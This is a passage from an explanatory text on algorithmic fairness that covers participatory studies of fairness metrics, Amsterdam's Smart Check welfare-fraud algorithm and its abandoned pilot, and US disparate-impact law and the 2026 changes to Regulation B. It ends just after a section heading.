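Someone without technical training can define a test by choosing the features to protect, such as age or gender, pairing each with a metric, and setting the largest gap she would accept. For the hiring tool, she might require that qualified applicants from both groups have the same chance of selection, to within five percentage points. The tool passes her test because its true positive rate is 80% in both groups. It fails another participant's test, which requires equal selection rates with the same tolerance, because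 it selects 45% of one group and 24% of the other. Somebody then has to combine their answers into one rule.

### Judging cases, choosing from a menu and writing a rule

Researchers can infer which metric people prefer by asking them which individual decisions look wrong, or which of two models is fairer, and then finding the metric that best fits the answers. Participants never have to read a formula, but several metrics may fit the same choice. Suppose someone prefers the original hiring tool to a version that selects 45 people from each group. She may care about equal error rates, or she may simply dislike that the second version selects at least 25 unqualified people from group B.

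Researchers can instead explain several metrics and let people choose. This removes the guesswork, but both methods limit people to metrics that experts have already defined, as Luo, Ghanta and colleagues point out in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026). Letting participants write their own criteria avoids this limit, but most of them need help turning an idea into something a computer can check, and the helper may change the idea.

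### What 26 people chose from a menu

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let people choose a metric from a menu or create their own. They recruited 30 people with no AI training for individual sessions of nearly two hours. The participants examined a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, using a German dataset of 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They ranked the features they wanted to protect, paired each with a metric, set a tolerance between 0% and 100%, and could then revise their ranking.

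AI researchers who use this dataset usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants chose six features on average, and every feature except loan size had at least one supporter. Fifteen of the 26 people in the final analysis wanted to protect applicants from being judged on whether they had registered a telephone. Together, the participants produced 128 pairs of features and metrics.

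| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only this feature leaves a person's rating the same | 31 |
| Custom | The participant's own rule, usually a combination of metrics | 28 |
| Equal true positive rates | Creditworthy people in each group get good ratings equally often | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Groups get good ratings equally often among people who are alike in some relevant way | 18 |
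| Consistency | Similar people get similar ratings | 18 |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates both match | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Groups get good ratings equally often | 0 |

Other metrics account for the remaining three pairs. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features, whereas experts often apply one metric to everything. Nobody chose demographic parity, which is among the metrics experts use most.

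The participants also set strict limits on gaps between groups. For foreign workers, those who chose equalized odds would accept an average gap of only 3.2%, while developers commonly allow about 10%. Limits this strict are hard to apply to small groups. The test data covered 200 applicants, and in a group with ten creditworthy people, one wrong rejection lowers the true positive rate by ten percentage points.

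The popularity of counterfactual fairness is a little worrying, because participants often chose it to remove the influence of irrelevant features, and it may not do that. The study's version changes one feature and holds all the others fixed, so any model that leaves out gender passes automatically, even if it relies on something closely linked to gender. Kusner and Loftus's fuller version would trace those links through a causal diagram. The few participants who combined the study's version with equal true positive rates had a better test, since the second condition can catch a disparity that the first misses.

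Luo and colleagues excluded four of the 30 recruits from the final analysis because the study was about outcomes. Those four judged a model's fairness by whether it used the right facts about a person's ability to repay, not by its results for different groups. Excluding them makes sense for the research question, but it means the reported preferences come only from people who already thought of fairness in terms of outcomes. All but one of the recruits had a university degree, and most were 30 or younger.

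### Criteria that fit no standard metric

In the study of self-written criteria, the same research group asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. The participants worked with the same credit data, and researchers then helped them turn their ideas into rules, writing new code during the session when the software could not express a rule. This produced 47 criteria.

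| Kind of criterion | Number | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal true positive rates for unskilled workers and everyone else |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 | Changing someone's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 | Among people with bad credit and shorter loans, foreign workers and others get good ratings equally often |
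| A rule about how the model works | 18 | 12 | Gender and age have no weight, and credit history has the most |

Thirteen participants tried to imagine the biases other people might face, and five drew on their own disadvantages. One participant treated people over 65 as a protected group, along with those under 25, although analyses of this dataset normally include only the young.

Half of the new outcome measures limited the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly rates as bad credit risks, without comparing groups. This share is the familiar false negative rate, but using it alone changes what counts as fair, because a lender can pass by making few mistakes even if they fall more heavily on some groups. The participants had reached much the same conclusion as the argument for capping false accusations of benefit fraud.

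More than half of the rules about how the model works banned certain features from its training. One participant asked why the bank needed to collect data on gender at all. These bans are easy to check but offer weak protection. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs did not use race, yet it still understated Black patients' needs. An expert could explain this before participants settle on their rules, but that risks steering them toward the expert's own view. A ban may also matter for its own sake, since people can reasonably object to being judged by their gender even when it doesn't change the result.

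### How the question changes the answer

People's preferences also depend on what they know about the cause of a gap. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Race A had three times as much training data. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

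People preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when participants had no information about them. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept this difference. That system was rated clearly higher than one that equalized accuracy at the midpoint, but its lead over one that gave everyone the higher accuracy was less certain. Any lead over the latter is odd, because giving everyone the higher accuracy would help one race without reducing accuracy for the other.

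Ratings also varied with how much training data each race had. When the race with higher accuracy had more data, participants showed no clear preference among the three systems. When it had less, they were more willing to keep the gap, perhaps because they concluded that cancer was harder to detect in the other race. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept disparities they consider legitimate. They also suggest that participants may have treated the original accuracies as a baseline, and that some may have doubted that 88% accuracy for both races was achievable.

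The experiment gives only indirect evidence about groups with different qualification rates, such as those in the hiring example. The researchers varied accuracy and the amount of data instead of base rates, which they thought would confuse people. They also recruited mainly people with some knowledge of machine learning, and excluded most of the 380 who started the survey because they didn't finish it or answered carelessly.

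### A voting algorithm for donated food

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to turn individual views into a working algorithm. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that distribute it. Staff matched donations with recipient organizations by hand, often choosing what was convenient, and a fifth of the organizations received 70% of the donations. Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients.

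Each participant began by comparing 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last donation. From these choices the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered to that person, which gave a personal scoring formula:

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

Participants could also write a scoring rule directly. Of the fifteen who compared their rule with the formula the computer had learned, ten chose the formula and five chose their own rule. The two methods could produce different priorities for the same person. One staff member's choices between pairs gave most weight to practical matters like travel time, while her written rule favored poorer areas. She found the written rule appealing as an ideal but chose the learned formula.

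For each donation, every participant's formula ranks all the eligible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda voting rule. If there are m recipients, the one in position k on a ranking gets m − k points. Suppose one formula ranks three recipients a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Then a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3 and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b comes first. The system shows the top twelve recipients to a staff member, who makes the final decision.

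All but one participant thought some groups' votes should count for more. Averaging their suggestions gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members split their 46% and eight people from recipient organizations split their 24%, so each staff member had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organization.

Lee and colleagues tested the participants' formulas in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of the organizations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's own decisions. More food went to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Picking recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly but would not have favored poorer areas, so the advantage of the formulas was that they directed food toward need. The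 simulation can't show whether volunteers would have agreed to make the trips.

### What combining answers does to disagreement

Participants in the food project disagreed about whether larger or smaller organizations should have priority. If one person gives size a weight of +1 and another gives it −1, the average is 0, and the combined rule ignores size, which neither of them wanted. Majority votes can also produce a rule that nobody proposed. If one person wants to protect gender and age, another gender and disability, and a third age and disability, each feature gets two votes out of three, so the group protects all three.

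Giving two groups' preferred fairness metrics equal weight can still require one group to concede more. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) train models on a weighted sum of accuracy and several fairness metrics. In one of their examples, a model predicts which patients will need frequent medical care. Health-care providers want similar predictions for similar patients of different races, while public health officials want similar average predictions for each race. On a scale where 1 means parity, the providers' metric reached 0.91 and the officials' 0.96 when each was given all the fairness weight. When they split the weight equally, the providers' metric fell to 0.81 and the officials' to 0.93. Rahman and colleagues based both groups' preferences on earlier literature, and no real providers or officials had agreed to the weights.

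Sometimes a group has no majority view. Suppose three people each rank three metrics for the hiring tool, knowing the tool cannot satisfy all three.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
| Omar | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Ruth | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |

Dana and Ruth prefer demographic parity to equalized odds. Dana and Omar prefer equalized odds to predictive parity. Omar and Ruth prefer predictive parity to demographic parity. Each metric loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's views are consistent.

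Whoever runs the vote can then decide the result. If the group first chooses between demographic parity and equalized odds, and the winner is compared with predictive parity, then predictive parity wins. If the group starts with equalized odds and predictive parity, demographic parity wins. Under the Borda rule, all three metrics tie with 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points each. If the organizer removes predictive parity from the options, demographic parity wins, and removing either of the other metrics produces a different winner.

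A more familiar danger of majority rule is that the majority can outvote the people most at risk. In the menu study, 12 of 26 participants wanted to protect applicants according to how many dependents they had. A majority vote would have left that feature out, even if those 12 were the only people with children to support. A group could give extra votes or a veto to those who stand to lose most, but it would first have to agree on who they are. Americans disagree about who is marginalized when they judge affirmative algorithms. Vetoes can also produce incompatible demands. If Omar insists on equalized odds and Ruth on predictive parity, no useful but imperfect tool can satisfy both while base rates differ.

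*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, a 2020 paper on algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. It names the food project's method among those it criticizes. But the food project also produced some of the discussion that a bare vote leaves out, because participants saw differences in priorities that the combined ranking would have hidden. A staff member began to question her own priorities when she saw that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. A volunteer trusted the organization less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food.

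### Indicators that start a discussion

An organization can also collect measures without combining them into one score. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people make small loans to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends borrowers to lenders, so it influences who gets funded. In three workshops, employees from different departments discussed what would make the recommendations fair.

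The researchers organized the results using a theory of workplace justice, which covers how people are treated, how decisions are made and who gets what.

| Kind of justice | A dilemma the employees raised | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional: respectful treatment and portrayal | A smiling photograph attracts lenders but may give that borrower an unfair advantage | Features of photographs; depth of information about borrowers |
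| Procedural: how decisions are made | Kiva can promote neglected loans, which one employee likened to "playing God", or let lenders choose freely | Share of lenders who search for themselves; lenders' opinions of the recommendations |
| Distributive: who gets what | Funding rates may look fair while the people involved feel unfairly treated | Risk to lenders compared with benefit to borrowers; feedback on fairness |

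Participants in every workshop picked three main indicators but struggled to turn them into an overall verdict. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues do not think an overall verdict is necessary. They want the indicators to help departments with different priorities discuss the same facts. This avoids the problems of averaging, but it leaves Kiva's managers to decide what happens when the discussion ends in disagreement.

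The approach also depends on who takes part, and no borrowers or lenders did. The researchers cite lenders' privacy and the practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties of involving borrowers in dozens of countries. One of the most popular indicators, which borrowers might not have chosen, was the share of lenders who return. Employees reasoned that returning lenders fund more borrowers. That is plausible, but the share could also rise because the site shows lenders the borrowers they already like, while others go unfunded.

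### Token, underpaid, unrepresentative or too late

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which participation mostly serves the organizer, and gives the example of companies that invite users to "co-creation" sessions to get ideas for new products. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarizes the criticism that such exercises can manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. For example, a bank could announce that its customers had chosen a 5% tolerance without mentioning that the bank had picked the customers, the options and the data.

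Most of the staff at commercial AI labs interviewed for *Going public* (2023) felt responsible for avoiding token participation, and some described a conflict with the needs of the business. In that situation, committing in advance to what participants will control is a stronger safeguard than good intentions. The food project did this when it let participants' formulas produce the rankings. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from models that many people contribute, although the researchers assembled and ran their own test systems centrally. The paper also raises the possibility of weighting votes by contribution, which could give the most say to those with the most data and money.

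Pay is the easiest of these problems to fix. The projects described here paid people little, with $10 an hour in the food project and a £15 voucher for nearly two hours in the menu study. Higher pay would make it easier for people on low incomes to take part, but it would not address the complaint that an organization keeps the lasting value of what participants tell it. Turkopticon, which *Power to the People?* (2022) describes as a participatory project, is a tool that lets workers on Mechanical Turk assess the people who hire them. It comes closer to addressing the complaint because its benefits go to the workers.

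The food project also shows how relying on volunteers can leave out the people with most at stake. All but one of the participants were white, and the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely see how the service works and that the nonprofit did not have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. The researchers planned to recruit more people from minority groups. This would help, but the majority on a panel that matched the population exactly could still outvote a small group.

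The hardest objection is that participants in the two credit studies could decide how to test a model, but not whether a bank should rate people this way. Someone who thinks poor applicants need grants, or that the bank should not collect certain data, cannot express that by setting a tolerance. Defenders can reply that many systems already exist, and that a better test of an existing model is worth having even if nobody asked the public before building it. That reply is fair for the credit studies as research, but much weaker for an organization still deciding whether to build. Such an organization could consult people while refusal is still possible, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council objected to a planned welfare check. *Power to the People?* counts abstaining as a form of participation, and an organization that takes this view has to treat a refusal to choose any metric as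 an answer.

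## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Its developers had to choose a target, the groups to compare and a fairness metric, and they consulted people on welfare before using the algorithm. They had good reason to be careful because, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud in a scandal involving a risk-profiling algorithm. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

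### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. They can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the applicant's home without warning. Investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to replace the caseworker's first screening with Smart Check, so that it would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

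The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up the effects of individual features so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

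The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using their results to label people as "investigation-worthy" or not. It admitted this labeling was open to subjective interpretation, so the labels could reflect investigators' biases, much as arrest records can reflect police biases.

### Sharing the burden of wrongful investigations

The city decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. This measure, the false positive share, divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those who really did need investigating:

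false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the share of the group that is investigation-worthy. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who turn out to need no investigation, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

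*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for its own developers, contains a decision tree that can lead to the same choice. The tree recommends comparing false positives when an intervention could hurt people, and missed cases when it is meant to help them. The handbook also notes that an auditor can calculate the false positive share without knowing how many unflagged people should have been flagged. But the tree recommends comparing errors only if the developers trust their labels. Smart Check's labels were subjective, which made that trust hard to justify.

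### The Participation Council says no

City staff presented the plan in the fall of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

According to the City of Amsterdam, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud, and it objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The council also considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when, by its figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

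The developers removed age and some other variables from the model on the council's advice, but they continued with the project, which the council had no power to stop. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection advisers had approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told reporters that "everyone was against it".

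### What the first model did

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
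|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last, the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Someone defending the model could therefore have chosen that measure and argued that any bias ran against Dutch people.

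The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labeled as worth investigating. Because of this difference, equalizing the city's chosen metric, the false positive share, would have left the groups with unequal false positive rates. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so their false positive rate would have been 13.70/40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have been about 30% more likely than a Dutch one to be wrongly flagged.

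The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city compared these results with its caseworkers' decisions, which few governments do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The caseworkers' bias may have caused the model's. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing, and the records would make Dutch applicants look safer than non-Dutch ones. A model trained on those records would then flag more non-Dutch applicants. The published comparison cannot confirm this explanation, but this possibility shows why investigation records are a poor guide to applicants who were not investigated.

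### Reweighting the data

The developers tried to correct the bias by making some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them worth investigating. Among those worth investigating, developers could count each Western person as 1.25 people and each non-Western person as 0.83. They would swap the two weights for people who needed no investigation. Half of each group would then count as worth investigating, and the model would be less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

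Amsterdam's weights worked in these directions and, in testing, almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city's tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

However, the gap in false discovery rates grew after reweighting, so the model did not become fairer by every measure. The theorems rule out only exact equality, so Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

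The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people who needed no investigation, and reweighting widened the gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the average for migrants could also leave the model biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods.

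### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's. The number of investigations rose, although reducing it had been one of the main aims, and the model was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating.

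In the City of Amsterdam's more favorable account, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better documented, since they published their code and the totals behind their findings. But Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* may go too far in calling the model "both biased and ineffective", at least with regard to the gap between women and men.

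If the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, that could be weak or moderately strong evidence of a disparity, depending on how many people it wrongly flagged overall. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap would be about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be about 2.1 times its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

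The journalists' data have other limits. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but they had to trust the city. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals covered characteristics such as gender and citizenship separately, so they cannot be used to test de Zwart's warning about migrant women.

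The model is also hard to compare with the caseworkers during the pilot, because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. If the model did replace the caseworkers, the city had to compare it with their earlier performance on different applicants.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

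### Could better engineering have saved it?

The rise in investigations has a plausible technical explanation. More than half of the people in the training data warranted investigation, but the old process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Suppose the shares were 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and that the features were equally informative in both groups. A score of 0.56 would then mean only about a 9% chance that someone needed investigating. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the cutoff to about 0.94.

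Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cutoff was probably too low and would have been easy to raise, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier tests, or investigators may have judged flagged cases differently. Chance may also have played a part. A higher cutoff would have led to fewer investigations, but it might have left the bias in place or moved it to other groups. De Koning's request for more time was therefore reasonable from an engineering standpoint, although more testing would have exposed more applicants to unnecessary investigations.

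### Did the city choose the wrong metric?

The false positive rate is a more natural measure than the city's for someone who has done nothing wrong, because it gives that person's chance of being wrongly investigated. The choice of measure matters a great deal here because the base rates in the table differ so much. If only 7% of each group needed investigating, the choice would hardly matter, because the false positive share would be 93% of the false positive rate in both groups.

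The city's metric also left out people the model missed. The table implies that the first model flagged 59% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed investigating and only 44% of the Dutch ones. If a missed case spares someone an unpleasant investigation, this difference favored Dutch applicants. But the city also hoped early checks would keep people from receiving money they would later have to repay. By that reasoning, the model did more to protect non-Dutch applicants from debt. The city would have had to decide which consequence mattered more before it could say which group the missed cases had harmed.

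These are good reasons to question the metric, but they do not explain the pilot's failure. The bias reappeared on the measure the city had chosen, and a different fairness metric would not have made the model better at finding applications with problems. Checking more groups might have helped parents, but each added group would have given the developers another disparity to reduce.

### Should the city have built it at all?

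The Participation Council's objection did not depend on how errors were distributed across groups. Suppose 3% of applicants commit fraud, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would flag 24 who had committed fraud and 97 who had not. These rates could be identical for every nationality and both sexes, and someone could still think it wrong to analyze 1,000 people's data and investigate 97 innocent people. The example is somewhat unfair to Smart Check because the system looked for mistakes of any kind, which are more common than fraud.

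Defenders of Smart Check can also point out that investigations continued after Amsterdam stopped using it. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. This is a strong argument against treating caseworkers as a neutral alternative, but it is weaker against the council, whose members had long said that the existing system discriminated too. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, heavy demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

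Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice from a Dutch nonprofit on risk profiling in welfare checks, takes a position between banning such systems and improving them. It says that people should judge each variable separately and that the city must be able to explain every selection. It also recommends random samples, which would have given Amsterdam evidence its training data lacked, about people whom caseworkers had never suspected. However, the city would have had to investigate some people without any grounds for suspicion.

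The elected city council could have decided whether any of this was acceptable, but it heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to launch, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the city still had to answer political questions such as when profiling is justified. The following April, the council endorsed the decision to stop the project. Groot Wassink had based that decision on the risk of bias, so the city never had to say whether it would have accepted Smart Check without that risk.

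## What laws and technical standards require

No law specified which fairness metric Amsterdam had to use. Anti-discrimination laws usually settle some of the value choices behind a metric, such as which groups deserve protection, and leave the rest to whoever builds or uses the system. US and EU laws differ in which of these choices they settle, and US federal policy changed sharply in 2025 and 2026.

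### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer sets a higher cutoff score for women than for men. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, without a good enough reason, even if nobody intends the harm.

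The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

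A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The worker must first show that a practice disproportionately excludes one group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity.

The four-fifths rule sets a numerical threshold for the first step. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The guidelines also let agencies act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one if it is based on only a few people.

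The guidelines also let agencies act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one if it is based on only a few people.

The hiring tool's ratio is 24/45, or 0.53. Any of three changes would raise it enough to pass, and the ratio alone doesn't show which one the employer made. The employer could keep group A's selections at 45 and select 36 people from group B, at least 16 of them unqualified. It could cut group A's selections from 45 to 30, which would help nobody. If it has to fill exactly 69 places, it could select 38 people from group A and 31 from group B.

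The four-fifths rule would therefore be a crude definition of fairness on its own, but an employer that fails it only has to explain itself. The employer could defend the tool if its test of who is "qualified" matches the job, but would struggle if it relied on past salaries. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes the legal question as whether a screening device measures "what the job requires", which is close to what Jacobs and Wallach mean by validity. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and explained how the law applies to AI selection tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023).

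### The US government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Its main argument was that employers and lenders who fear liability for unequal results will balance their decisions by race. An executive order cannot repeal a law, so agencies have been changing their own rules one at a time.

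On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, the lending rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, effective July 21. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, compares the old and new texts. Regulation B had recognized disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The Bureau now says the Act includes no such test. Under the amended rule, a neutral-looking criterion violates the regulation only if a lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

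Goel's example of a lender that scores people by neighborhood and ignores their incomes shows the difference. Under the old text, a rejected Black applicant could show that the scores excluded Black people disproportionately, and that adding incomes would predict repayment at least as well with less disparity. Now the applicant needs evidence that the lender used neighborhoods to exclude people by race. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) gives emails and other documents as examples of such evidence. But a machine-learning model can use a stand-in for race that nobody looked for, in which case no such email exists. Consumer advocates rightly expect the change to matter more as lenders adopt AI.

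The bureau's main reason was its view that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no wording that covers effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because of that law's wording. NCLC replies that congressional reports from the 1970s show lawmakers wanted the *Griggs* approach to apply to credit, and that regulators under both parties accepted this for decades. The bureau's argument about the text is serious, but the history supports NCLC. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so they will decide the question themselves.

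Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, also presented the rule as part of ending race-based policies. The effects test does not itself require lenders to consider race, so this reason depends on how lenders respond to the test. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes the same complaint in a lawsuit against New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, claiming that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

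The complaint has some merit. An employer that lowered the cutoff only for group B would improve its ratio by committing disparate treatment. But firms often have other options. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, reduced a racial disparity by changing what a model predicted, and they made the same change for everyone. It is still disputed whether a firm may choose a prediction target because of its racial results. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, says employers break the law if demographic data motivate their decisions "in whole or in part". Read strictly, her position could prohibit even choosing a target for this reason.

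The new Regulation B also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who can join special programs for disadvantaged borrowers. This was one of the few ways US credit law had allowed lenders to use group membership to redress harm.

### Lawsuits and state laws

The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the credit rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the bureau did not properly answer objections. The proposal had drawn more than 60,000 comments in 32 days. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

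Disparate impact survives in other laws. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders that they may still be liable under such laws. A national lender may therefore need to keep testing its models for disparate impact even though the federal credit regulator no longer asks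 it to.

### The end of the four-fifths rule

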